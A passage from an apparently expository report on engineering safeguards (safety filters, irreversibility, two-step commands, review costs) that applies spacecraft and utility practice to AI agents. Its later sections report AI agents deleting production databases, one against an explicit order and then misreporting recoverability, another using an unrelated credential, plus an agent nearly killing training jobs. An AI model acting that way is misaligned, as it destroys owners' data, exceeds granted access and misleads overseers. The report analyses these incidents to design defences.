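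The successful crossing doesn't prove that the decision was sound. If the third attempt had carried a 20 percent chance of getting stuck, it would still have succeeded four times in five. If a team raises a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient, the limit will eventually protect nothing. The team therefore needs a reason to believe the new limit is safe, beyond wanting to finish the drive.

A drive on sol 1347 gives an example of such a reason. The ground was so featureless that visual odometry kept failing, and these failures had ended two recent drives. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planners turned off the usual check for these failures and instead required visual odometry to succeed at least once every 20 metres. They based this looser limit on the design specifications, which state that the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels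 for 20 metres without moving forward. The ground there was also firm.

The team also changed the limit on how steep a slope AutoNav may plan to drive on. It started at 16 degrees, based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand dunes. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team raised it to 20 degrees and then to 24 as Perseverance moved into steeper terrain. Before the second change, they ran thousands of simulations on varied terrain. A separate limit, which stops the rover if its measured tilt exceeds 25 degrees, stayed the same.

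The planning limit is an onboard gate that rejects routes based on predicted tilt. Raising it reduced the gap between it and the measured limit from nine degrees to one, so the rover now depends more on the measured limit if a prediction is slightly wrong. After the change, AutoNav no longer stopped for lack of an acceptable route, but the rover was attempting harder ground, and the slip limit cut short four of the five drives between sols 1251 and 1264.

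A command that changes a limit needs at least as much checking as a drive command. The loss of Mars Global Surveyor began with a mistaken upload that disabled the limits on its solar panels. A generator that can change its own limits can also remove them, by mistake or on purpose.

### Predictive safety filters

A fixed limit works badly when the danger depends on several things. A cart 1.5 metres from a wall is safe at walking pace but not at 10 metres a second. A predictive safety filter considers both distance and speed by checking whether the machine could still avoid danger after the proposed action.

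The simplest version accepts an action only if a backup plan would still bring the machine to a safe state afterwards, without breaking any constraint on the way. Otherwise it runs the last backup plan that it verified. Let *x* be the machine's present state, *u* the proposed action, and *f* a model that predicts the next state. The filter accepts *u* if it can find backup actions *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ that meet these conditions:

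- *x*₁ = *f*(*x*, *u*), the state that the proposed action leads to
- *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) for each backup action in turn
- every state on the way is in *X*, the set of permitted states, and every action is in *U*, the set of permitted actions
- the final state, *x*ₙ₊₁, is in *S*, a set of states that the machine can hold safely

Suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.5 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 2 m/s². The generator asks it to hold its speed for another half second. The backup plan is to brake fully until it stops. At speed *v* and braking rate *a*, the cart needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, which here is 4/4 = 1 metre. If *d* is the distance to the wall and *t* the length of the proposed action, the filter accepts the request only if:

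*d* − *vt* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*)

Holding speed for half a second would move the cart 1 metre and leave 0.5 metres to the wall, but the cart needs 1 metre to stop. The filter rejects the request and brakes at once, and the cart stops 0.5 metres from the wall. A check that covered only the next half second would have accepted the request, because the cart would not have hit anything in that time.

The same reasoning protects the cart at every later step. Each action the filter accepts comes with a new backup plan, and when it rejects one, it still has the previous plan. This works only if the cart has a valid backup plan at the start, the model is accurate, and the cart can hold the final state indefinitely.

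The filter doesn't depend on how the generator chose the action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, 2018) designed theirs for controllers that learn by trial and error, but suggest that it could also overrule a student driver. Learned controllers need this kind of protection. A table of control methods in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the built-in guarantees of model-free trial-and-error learning as "none intrinsic". *Physical AI* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI, in which a separate mechanism confines the AI to a narrower range of actions that engineers have validated.

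#### Interfering as little as possible

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter doesn't simply reject an unsafe action. It looks for the acceptable action closest to the one proposed. For the cart, this means braking at only 0.88 m/s² for the half second and fully after that. The table compares the distances the cart would need to stop, first with the expected brakes and then with full braking 10 percent weaker than expected:

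| Choice | Expected brakes | Weaker brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed for half a second, then brake fully | 2.00 m | 2.11 m |
| Brake fully at once | 1.00 m | 1.11 m |
| Brake gently for half a second, then fully | 1.50 m | 1.57 m |

The smallest change to the request uses the whole 1.5 metres, so with weaker brakes the cart hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor differences from the model can make such a filter fail. They propose a way to guide the machine back to a state from which the filter works again. Their 2018 design also includes a safety margin that is larger for predictions further ahead.

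Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, put such a filter on a 23.2-tonne loader that moves soil and gravel. The loader is hard to model accurately because it has no sensors for its current gear or hydraulic pressure. An AI controller learned to follow speed commands, and the filter uses a simple model of how the loader and controller behave together, with a margin for error. The filter updates the planned speed and steering four times a second. In simulation the loader avoided every obstacle, and Roullier and colleagues report that it also worked safely under production conditions.

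#### Blocking safe actions

A filter can block a safe action because it tests the backup plan instead of what the generator will do next. Suppose a vehicle has to cross a railway line, and its only backup plan is to stop. If it drove on for half a second and then braked, it would come to rest on the tracks, so the filter blocks the crossing, even though driving straight across and stopping on the far side would have been safe.

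*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness and compares three designs. One design, gatekeeper, can reduce the problem by testing later times for switching to the backup plan. It could approve the crossing after finding that the vehicle can drive for three seconds and then stop safely on the other side. The method in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) tests several backup plans at once, so a vehicle that can't brake in time may still be able to swerve. In the paper's simulations, this led to fewer failures than relying on a single plan.

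### Approving constraints instead of commands

If limits and filters can keep a machine safe, people could approve the constraints and let the machine choose its own commands. The best argument for this is that the machine has information when it acts that nobody had when the commands were due. A command fixed in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The constraints also cover routes and schedules that no reviewer thought of, and a team can examine a few constraints more carefully than a long series of actions.

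AutoNav drives the rover within the waypoints, zones and limits that planners set. The rover once covered 699.9 metres over three sols without anyone checking its position in between.

Verma and colleagues report that, up to October 2022, the rover had evaluated the terrain autonomously on 88 percent of the distance it drove, compared with about 7 percent on earlier NASA missions. But it chose its own way around obstacles for 75.6 percent. For most of the rest, it mapped the ground but followed a path sent from Earth. Maimone and colleagues report that over 90 percent of the 42.3 kilometres driven by December 2025 was autonomous, and that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for about 75 percent.

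Approving constraints also has a drawback, because a badly chosen one affects every drive. With its original settings, AutoNav could not find acceptable routes through the rocky, sloping ground the rover reached on sol 1096. People had to plan the drives for two months, and those drives averaged 43 metres, compared with 130 metres for AutoNav drives. The harder terrain accounts for some of that difference. A limit that is too loose could be worse, since it might permit the same dangerous choice day after day.

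People also still have to judge whether the machine will do what they want. *Command Errors* argues that greater onboard autonomy relieves the ground system of some responsibility for safety, but none of the responsibility for checking the operators' intent. Simulating one predicted outcome is no longer enough for that check, because operators need to see a representative range of the choices the machine might make.

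### The On Board Planner

Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has also chosen when to carry out many of its activities. Previously, a master sequence fixed the times of activities, heating and sleep in advance, so planners had to allow for the worst case. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took, on average, 28 percent less time than allocated.

With the On Board Planner, people specify the activities, when each may run, and the conditions that must hold. For example, an image may have to follow a drive, or the battery may have to stay above a certain charge. The planner schedules activities in order of priority. If an activity finishes early, the planner can start the next one sooner or let the rover sleep. If an activity runs late, the planner can delay the next one or make a new schedule.

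#### Testing before use

The schedule can change in many ways, so the engineers couldn't test every outcome. They divided the planner's work into capabilities, such as heating and managing energy, and wrote tests for each. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The engineers forced A to fail and confirmed that the planner dropped C but still ran two later activities.

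They also converted plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars into the new format. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, describe four test environments, each with more real equipment than the last:

| Environment | Planner software | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
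| Workstation | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Rover on Earth | Real | Real | Real | Real |

The engineers ran most of the formal tests on workstations, about eight times faster than real time. They completed 182 test cases and opened 59 problem reports. According to Parjan and Gaines, some problems led to software fixes and others to workarounds such as new flight rules. Several of the most serious problems involved heating, because the planner has to warm motors before use and keep track of heaters while the rover's main computer is asleep.

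Full rehearsals on the Earth rover followed in July and November 2022. The team then tried basic capabilities three times on Perseverance between May and July 2023, and held a final rehearsal on the Earth rover that August. More than 150 staff completed training before regular use began.

#### Results on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had run 384 plans over 656 sols by 25 September 2025. No anomaly had forced the team to return to the old method, although they did so deliberately while the Sun blocked communication. Reich and Chien count six in-flight anomalies up to early 2025.

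Flexible timing helped on sol 1250, when part of the robotic arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than the models predicted. Under the old method, the first command to move the arm would have run at its fixed time and caused a fault, as had happened eight times before with various activities. The planner waited instead, and the rover completed both the arm activity and a later drive.

In its first year, the planner saved about 10 percent of the energy from the rover's generator, but the rover had to discard about half of the saved energy because its battery was often full. The planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving. These estimates come from Verma and colleagues at JPL, which developed the planner, and depend on a judgement of what the rover would have done under the old method.

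The record is good evidence for approving constraints on the timing of activities, but weaker evidence for letting a machine write the activities, because people still wrote and checked the command sequences that the planner scheduled. The planner is also a fixed procedure, simple enough for engineers to prove that it always finishes, and that proof would not cover an AI model that writes new commands.

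### When a machine can't reach a safe state

The main objection to relying on limits is that many machines can't stop safely, or can't do so in time. At 2 m/s, the cart needs a metre to stop. If its filter starts working when the cart is 0.9 metres from the wall, the filter can't find a valid backup plan. Braking is still the best choice, but it won't prevent a collision.

A rover is an unusually easy case because it moves slowly and can usually stop and wait. An aircraft can't stop in the air. Some chemical reactions keep releasing heat after the feed valve closes, so a plant may also need emergency cooling. Aborting NEAR's engine burn left the spacecraft tumbling.

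Even on Perseverance, stopping can cause damage. On four sols, a steering motor stalled and its brake closed while the motor was still turning, which can wear down both parts. Each brake shared an electrical channel with another motor's brake and could not close until both motors had stopped, so the stalled motor could spin backwards in the meantime. The engineers allow each motor five such events over the mission, and one motor had three within 156 sols. JPL suspended driving until it had changed nine settings so that a different fault would trigger first and slow the motor in a controlled way. According to Maimone and colleagues, those changes later caused unnecessary stops and required another adjustment.

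When no state is fully safe, designers have to choose which harm to accept. *FAITH* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay out of a certain area. It keeps its balance after a light push, but if the push is too hard, it falls away from the area while protecting its head and hands. Designers have to rank harms to produce this response, because a rule that only required the robot to stay upright would be useless once it could no longer balance.

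People should make their final checks while the system can still reach a safe state. A spacecraft in a stable orbit can postpone its landing if something looks wrong. Once it is close to the ground, shutting down the engine would make it fall, so operators have to settle any doubts about the landing sequence while it is still in orbit.

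## Irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if no available step afterwards can restore an acceptable state in time and without unacceptable loss. Shutting down a lander's engine just above the ground is an example.

By this definition, the same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. An explosive bolt holds two parts of a spacecraft together until a small charge breaks it. If the bolt fires by mistake on the ground, a technician can replace it, but nobody can do that in flight. A fixed list of "irreversible commands" will therefore sometimes be wrong.

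### Permanent, serious or uncertain

An irreversible action can be less serious than a reversible one. Permanently deleting one of two identical photographs of a rock does almost no harm, but a ten-hour computer outage at a large airport can cost millions, even if the staff restore every system.

Irreversibility is different from uncertainty about the outcome. Firing a well-tested explosive bolt has a predictable result that nobody can undo, while changing an unfamiliar setting on a test computer may have a surprising result that an engineer can reverse in a minute. More simulation would reduce uncertainty about the setting, but it wouldn't make firing the bolt reversible.

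Some scales combine reversibility and the extent of the harm into one score. Anthropic graded the harm done by coding agents on a scale from 0, a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a production database, which a live service depends on, scores 7. A single score makes sessions easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether a backup exists, which an operator needs to know before approving the deletion.

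Hayden and Tumer distinguish "hard" from "soft" critical events on space missions. If a hard event fails, the consequences are irreversible, while engineers may find a way around the failure of a soft one. This classification is about failures, but some actions are also irreversible when they succeed, such as firing an explosive bolt, which breaks the bolt even when it fires on time.

### Hard cases

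Perseverance can't reopen a sample tube after sealing it. Before sealing it, the rover can tip the sample out, as it did in early 2022 after pebbles jammed its sampling system. In 2025, with few empty tubes left, the team began leaving some full tubes unsealed so that it could later replace a sample with a better one. Those samples were less protected in the meantime.

Opening a relief valve on an overpressurised tank releases gas that nobody can put back. Leaving the valve shut may burst the tank, which is also irreversible and much worse. A gate that blocked every irreversible action would be dangerous here because it would keep the valve shut regardless of the risk of doing nothing.

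Deleting a database is reversible if its backup works. If the backup is untested, operators should treat the deletion as irreversible until somebody has restored the backup on another machine and checked the data.

An email program's "undo send" button usually holds the message for a few seconds, so it prevents the sending instead of reversing it. Once the message has been sent, whether the sender can repair a mistake depends on the content. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time. If the email contained a password, the sender can change the password, which restores an acceptable state even though the recipient still has the message. If it contained a patient's diagnosis, the sender can't make the recipient forget it.

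A series of reversible steps can also be irreversible as a whole. Suppose a drone has enough charge for ten kilometres and flies away from its base one kilometre at a time. After six kilometres, it can still undo the last step by flying back one kilometre, but it can't get home, because it has charge for only four of the six kilometres back. A check that tests only whether the drone can undo each step would approve the first nine.

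Actions that are reversible individually can also be irreversible together. If an agent deletes either a live database or its backup, someone can recreate it from the other, but if the agent deletes both, the data are lost. A gate for a series of actions therefore has to check whether an acceptable state is still reachable after each one, as a predictive safety filter does with its backup plan.

### How NASA recovered Voyager 2

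Even a small mistake can be permanent if it cuts off the operators' means of correcting it. On 21 July 2023, commands from NASA turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), the spacecraft was 19.9 billion kilometres away and could no longer receive commands or return data. At that distance, a two-degree error puts the centre of the antenna's beam almost 700 million kilometres from Earth.

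Suzanne Dodd, the Voyager project manager, told NPR (2023) that the command had contained an error. Cosmos' *How did NASA lose and recover Voyager 2?* (2023) explains that the team had noticed the wrong values and rebuilt the command correctly, but then accidentally sent the earlier version. The review had worked, and comparing the corrected file with the one about to be transmitted would have prevented the team from sending the wrong file.

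NASA had programmed Voyager 2 to reset its orientation several times a year, using the Sun and the star Canopus as references to point its antenna at Earth. The reset needed no command from Earth, so it could restore contact even when the spacecraft couldn't receive commands. The next one was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake.

The team tried to regain contact sooner. By 1 August, several antennas together had detected the spacecraft's carrier signal, which was too faint to contain readable data but confirmed that Voyager 2 was still operating. The Canberra station, the only one in NASA's network that still has a line of sight to the spacecraft, then sent a single command to turn the antenna back to Earth. Canberra used NASA's highest-power transmitter, according to Ahmed (2023), and the signal was about 250 percent stronger than usual, according to Cosmos. The command took 18.5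 hours to arrive, and the reply took another 18.5 hours. Full contact returned on 4 August, two weeks after the mistake.

NASA JPL had warned that this attempt might fail. Because of the automatic reset, failure would likely have meant ten more weeks of silence rather than the end of the mission. The stronger signal worked first, so the incident didn't test the reset, but the spacecraft carries out that procedure several times a year, which makes it much more trustworthy than an untested backup.

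A recovery step should not depend on anything that could be damaged by the mistake it is meant to correct. Voyager 2's reset met this condition, but on Mars Global Surveyor the mistaken upload also corrupted the direction the antenna was supposed to point in an emergency.

### Commands in two steps

Engineers often divide a hazardous command into two. One command arms a circuit, for example by connecting an explosive bolt to its power supply, and another fires it, so a single stray or mistaken command is not enough to set off the bolt. NASA's safety rules for Space Shuttle payloads went further and required at least three independent inhibits, or barriers, against any function whose accidental operation could be catastrophic.

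The barriers against an irreversible action have to be independent. If a planner copies a block containing both "arm" and "fire" into the wrong place, the two commands give no more protection than one.

#### Select before operate

Power utilities use a two-step exchange called select-before-operate for circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. Operators can usually close a breaker again after opening it by mistake, but closing one onto a line under repair can kill the person working on it. EPRI, a research organisation for the electricity industry, warns that variations in everyday switching can lead to errors that endanger staff and cut off customers' power.

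DNP3 is a set of rules for messages between a control centre and remote equipment. DNP Users Group's *A DNP3 Protocol Primer* (2005) explains that electricity and water companies use it to trip breakers, start motors and open valves. In Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations*, the exchange works like this:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message with everything the operation needs, such as which breaker to trip and how long to hold the signal.
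2. The device in the substation starts a timer and sends back an identical copy, without moving anything.
3. The control centre compares the copy with its original message.
4. If they match, the control centre sends the same content again as an "operate" message.
5. The device compares "operate" with "select". If the two match and the timer hasn't run out, it carries out the command and sends a confirmation.

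The device refuses an "operate" message that arrives too late or has no matching "select". It can also refuse if the value is out of range or somebody has switched the equipment to local control.

The exchange protects against garbled messages and old commands that arrive unexpectedly. Software Toolbox describes the final confirmation as a sign that the operation succeeded, but its list of status codes defines "accepted" only as "initiated or queued for processing". The software can get better evidence that the breaker moved by reading the device's state after the command.

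Utilities can also skip the first step. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* lists a "direct operate" command, which activates the output immediately. Software Toolbox's product uses this command by default because it takes less bandwidth, so an operator who wants the two-step protection has to turn it on.

#### Reservation and feedback

Under IEC 61850, an international standard for substation equipment, when a control program selects a breaker, the device reserves it for that program until the operation ends or the time limit expires, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*. The device refuses requests from other programs, as Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* explains. This prevents two control rooms from giving conflicting commands to the same breaker.

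In one version, the "select" message also contains the intended action. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) points out that, before anyone sends "operate", the device can then check its interlocks and refuse to open the breaker. It can also reject a request whose timestamp is too old.

Under another option in the standard, called "enhanced security", the device sends a final message only when the equipment is ready for the next command. The name does not refer to cybersecurity, and NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) suggests that "control with confirmed feedback" would be a better one. With this option, a breaker whose spring has to recharge after a trip reports its new position at once, but sends the final message only after the spring has recharged.

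The manual *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC* shows the order of events when a breaker closes. The device accepts the command, reports that the breaker is between positions, and then reports that it has closed. It sends the final message and releases the reservation only after that.

#### When a program sends both steps

In *Clarification on the ctlModel 1/3*, part of an IEC 61850 discussion, Cvejic describes the "select" step as a way to let the operator "think twice before Operate". A program doesn't benefit from this pause. Inductive Automation's *system.dnp3.selectOperateBinary* documents a function that lets a script select and operate a device in a single call. If the script contains the wrong breaker, the select and operate messages will both contain that error and still match. DroneServer's one-time code had a similar weakness, because a model could cut the motors by returning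 the code itself.

The two-step exchange can provide a second judgement if different parties control the steps. For example, an AI agent might be allowed only to select a breaker, while a person or a separate program checks the selection and sends "operate". Because the standard reserves a selected breaker for the program that selected it, both parties would have to work through a shared control program that enforces this division.

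IEC 61850 commands also contain a code identifying their origin. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) lists different codes for human operators and automatic functions at each of three levels: beside the equipment, in the substation's control room, and at a remote centre. In the paper's tests, a device set to accept only commands from beside the equipment refused those from the other two levels.

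These settings are less useful for keeping an AI agent out. They accept or refuse all commands from a level, whether a person or an automatic function sent them. The sending system also supplies the code, so an agent working through the operators' own screen would send its commands with the code for a human operator.

### Hold points and execution in stages

At a hold point, work stops until somebody confirms that stated conditions are met. The rules for docking the Space Shuttle with the space station, as Hayden and Tumer summarize them, included several such checks:

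| Stage | Condition for continuing | If the condition isn't met |
|---|---|---|
| Before coming within 400 feet | Two large solar arrays are at set angles | Wait for up to one orbit and try again |
| Before coming within 170 feet | The arrays on the Russian modules are also in position | Wait for up to one orbit and try again |
| 20 seconds after the docking mechanism makes contact | The station has stopped controlling its orientation | Send the command again from a backup source |
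| 65 seconds after contact | The same | Open the latches and abandon the docking |

The crew has fewer options as the shuttle gets closer. At 400 feet, they can wait for an orbit. After contact, they have about a minute before the forces on the docking mechanism may become too great.

A hold point is useful only if the available measurements can reveal the problem. Hayden and Tumer looked at what NASA could have measured before several accidents. For Challenger and CONTOUR, a comet mission lost in 2002, they list no measurement that could have informed the decision to fire the rocket. Both accidents involved solid-fuel motors, which engineers can't simply shut down after ignition. Another pause before ignition would have given the teams more time but no new evidence from the vehicle.

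The last chance to catch some mistakes comes years before they take effect. The switches meant to open the parachute on Genesis, a capsule that returned samples from space, were installed backwards. According to Hayden and Tumer, monitoring the descent probably could not have saved the capsule unless controllers could open the parachute remotely. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has a rule requiring a test or inspection of every part that someone might install the wrong way round, which would have caught the fault on the ground.

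Operators can also carry out an action in stages. Someone who plans to delete 10,000 old files can delete ten, check that the right ones have gone, and then continue with the rest. If the selection is wrong, they lose ten files instead of 10,000. This works when the first part is typical of the rest and any harm appears before the next stage begins. Hitomi's faulty thruster settings did no harm for almost four weeks, so waiting a day after the upload would not have revealed the error. Operators can't break an explosive bolt in stages, because it can't be partly broken.

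The recovery step needs the same care as the action. A faulty abort script sent the NEAR spacecraft tumbling, so an operator who counts on an abort at a hold point should test the abort beforehand.

### When a review pays for itself

Careful review of every action is expensive, and the reviewers' attention declines. Operators therefore have to decide which actions deserve it. Suppose that 0.2 percent of actions contain a serious error, that a review catches 80 percent of the errors, and that each review costs $50. If *L* is the loss that catching an error avoids, a review pays for itself when:

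0.002 × 0.8 × *L* > $50, or *L* > $31,250

Counting gives the same result. In 10,000 actions there are 20 errors, and the reviews catch 16 of them. The reviews cost $500,000 in total, or $31,250 for each error caught.

The threshold depends heavily on how often the generator makes errors and what share of them reviewers catch. If a new generator made errors in 2 percent of its actions, review would save money only when an error would cost more than $3,125. At the original error rate, if reviewers caught only 13.6 percent of errors, as the testers who approved Claude Code's commands did, the threshold for a $50 review would be about $184,000. Reviews that stop good actions also cause delays, which raise the threshold further.

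The relevant loss is what remains after any recovery. Suppose that a database is worth $200,000 and that trying to restore it from a backup costs $3,000:

| Chance that the backup works | Average loss if someone deletes the database by mistake | Is a $50 review worth it? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $5,000 | No |
| 90% | $23,000 | No |
| 70% | $63,000 | Yes |
| No backup | $200,000 | Yes |

The review stops being worthwhile once the backup is more than about 86 percent likely to work, so one successful test of the backup may save more money than many reviews.

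#### Where the average misleads

An average is a reasonable guide only for a company that can absorb each loss and carry on. Over 1,000 commands with an error rate of 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one error is 86 percent. A review that catches 80 percent of errors reduces that chance to 33 percent. If every such error would destroy the team's only spacecraft, the team has no later missions over which to average the loss, so it may reasonably spend much more on review than the formula would justify.

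The formula also fails when nobody can put an upper limit on the loss. Suppose an error has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. A $10 billion disaster would add $10,000 to the average loss from an error, well below the $31,250 threshold, while a $100 billion disaster would add $100,000, well above it. The decision then depends on a figure nobody can measure. In such cases, a fixed requirement for review or an interlock is easier to defend than a calculation.

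Other people may bear the loss, too. A mistaken switching command might cost a utility $20,000 in repairs and its customers $2 million in lost business. A utility that counted only its own costs would skip the review, even though its customers would have paid for it.

### Undo in software

Software can make many actions reversible that would otherwise be permanent. The common methods work at different times:

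- A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it brings back everything from that moment but loses all later changes.
- With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but erases them only after a waiting period, such as 30 days. Until then, someone can bring them back.
- A transaction groups changes to a database so that they become permanent only when the user commits them. Before that, a single command cancels them all.

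For example, someone who expects to delete 12 test accounts can run the deletion inside a transaction and check how many rows it affected. If the count is 12,000, they can roll back the transaction without losing any data.

Cancelling a database transaction restores only the database. If the program has already sent an email or opened a valve, cancelling doesn't unsend the email or close the valve. Programmers can pair each outside action with another that compensates for it, such as a refund for a payment, but a refund comes after the mistake and may not cover its consequences. If wrong settings make a robot arm hit something, restoring the earlier settings doesn't repair the damage.

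Snapshots and delayed deletion can help undo an action, but snapshots take up storage, and delayed deletion is unsuitable when the law requires a company to erase personal data promptly. No one who can delete the live data should be able to delete the snapshots, because one mistake or one stolen password could then remove both.

### Production data deleted by AI agents

Several AI agents have deleted data that a live service depended on. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the programming company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the production database and then reported that the earlier version could not be restored. Lemkin tried restoring it, and it worked. The agent's report was not evidence of whether the deletion could be reversed, and a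 reassuring report would not have been either.

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud computing resources. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers without moving the list, so Terraform created duplicates, and he asked Claude Code to remove them. During the clean-up, the agent loaded an older list that described the production system. It then ran the command to destroy everything on the list, which would have been appropriate for the duplicates but now applied to the production system.

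Another case followed in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test system when it ran into a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's production database at Railway, its hosting provider. Railway's system carried out the deletion after a single request, without requiring confirmation.

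| Case | What was lost | What came back | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies | The data, through Replit's rollback function | Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and announced a mode in which the agent only plans |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Two and a half years of course submissions, along with the automatic snapshots | The data, about a day later, from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff found | Grigorev turned on deletion protection, stored backups outside Terraform's control, set up regular restore tests and took over destructive commands personally |
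| PocketOS, April 2026 | The production database and the backups on the same volume | The data, within days, from Railway's own disaster backups | Railway changed the request so that it delays deletion |

All three owners got their data back, but Grigorev and Crane could not have counted on it. The copies they controlled had disappeared with the originals, because the same command could reach both. They recovered their data from copies that their providers happened to hold. Both deletions turned out to be reversible, but a careful reviewer would have treated them as irreversible beforehand.

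These cases are well publicised, so they can't show how often agents delete production data or how often the owners recover it, but they show that an instruction doesn't reliably stop an agent. Lemkin's agent had an explicit order not to make changes. A database password that allowed reading but not deleting would have stopped it however it interpreted the order, and a token limited to one task would have stopped the agent at PocketOS.

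An automated reviewer can also stop a deletion before it happens. Anthropic reports that during a long internal session, Claude tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 groups of processes and queued deletions that would have shut down AI training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The reviewer in auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

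## Which practices carry over to general-purpose AI agents

The agents that deleted these databases faced far fewer checks than a rover drive does, and an obvious remedy is to give them the same checks. Rover planners make mistakes, and nobody can repair the rover, but the mission survives because the team catches most bad sequences before transmission. The rules, simulations and signoffs apply to a command file no matter who wrote it. AI agents also make mistakes, so the same checks should protect a company's servers, bank account or laboratory.

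This argument borrows six conditions from physical operations:

- The machine accepts a fixed list of commands.
- The operators know its state.
- They have a tested model of how it behaves.
- They have time to review each sequence.
- One team is responsible for the machine.
- The generator doesn't work against the check.

Consider three agents. A cloud agent creates, changes and removes a company's servers, databases and access permissions. An office agent sends email and pays invoices. A laboratory agent programs a robot that moves samples between instruments. The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements:

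| Condition | Cloud agent | Office agent | Laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of commands | Only if it can't run programs of its own | Yes for payments, but an email can contain any text | Mostly |
| Known state | Mostly on record, but other people keep changing it | Account balances, but not what recipients know or want | Instrument settings, but not always what is on the bench |
| Tested model | A working copy of the system | For the payment software, not for the recipients | A simulator with gaps, such as liquids |
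| Time to review | Usually, except during an outage | Usually | Before a run, but not during a movement |
| One responsible owner | Often several teams | The sender, though recipients may bear the loss | Usually |
| Generator not working against the check | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

### Commands, state and ownership

A rover's command dictionary lists everything the rover can do, so a program can check each line of a command file against it. An agent that can run Python has no such list, because a single command to run a script might delete files, send messages or rent a hundred servers. Users often allow such commands without a check. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent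 allowed an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

Operators can make an agent's commands easier to check by replacing general tools with narrow ones. For example, an office agent might be able to pay only through a function that takes a supplier, an invoice and an amount. A program can then check that the supplier is on the approved list, that the invoice is unpaid and that the amount matches the invoice. Email is harder to restrict because the message body is free text. A program can check the recipients and attachments, but it can't use a range check to distinguish a tactful message from a damaging one.

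The state of the cloud agent's system is harder to know than a rover's, because a rover mostly changes in response to its own team's commands. An agent may believe that a resource exists only for testing when other people depend on it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes like this among the reasons agents take dangerous actions. Giving the agent more information doesn't always solve the problem. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic system may be too large for one prompt, so a prediction may lack the fact that decides the outcome.

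The system's state may also change during the review. If other people and programs change it at random an average of six times an hour, the chance that nothing changes during a half-hour review is only about 5 percent. Most changes won't matter. If one in a hundred does, the chance of a relevant change during the review is about 3 percent, which is small for one action but adds up over hundreds.

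Most office and cloud work could wait for a review. For example, an invoice due on Friday can be held for an hour on Tuesday. But people use agents to save time, and according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Responsibility becomes less clear when an agent divides a job among subagents, which take their instructions from the first agent instead of the user. Those instructions appear in a subagent's record where a user's request would, so a reviewer could wrongly assume the user authorised everything in them. Claude Code's automated reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it and reviews the subagent's actions before the subagent returns its results. Rover teams have no close equivalent of this problem, because the people who write a sequence know who asked for it.

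### Dry runs

A dry run reports what an action would change without changing it. Terraform, the program involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, has a "plan" command that works like this:

1. It reads the files in which the user has described the resources they want.
2. It reads its own list of the resources it manages and asks the cloud provider for their current settings.
3. It compares the two descriptions.
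4. It prints what it would create, change and destroy, with a count of each.

If a user expects to remove five duplicate servers and the plan lists 60 resources to destroy, something is wrong. A plan for the DataTalks.Club command would presumably have listed the production database, but someone would still have had to read the plan.

A user can also save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, which ties the approval to the plan's content, much as the trapped-ion laboratory's tokens do. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own list of resources has changed since the plan was made. This check doesn't detect changes that someone makes by hand in the provider's control panel after that point.

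A dry run is closer to a list of changes than to a simulation of their effects. Suppose the cloud agent reduces a database from 16 processors to 2. The plan correctly shows the changed number, but not that orders will fail on Monday morning when customers return. A rover simulator with the same limitation would predict how far the wheels will turn but not where the rover will end up.

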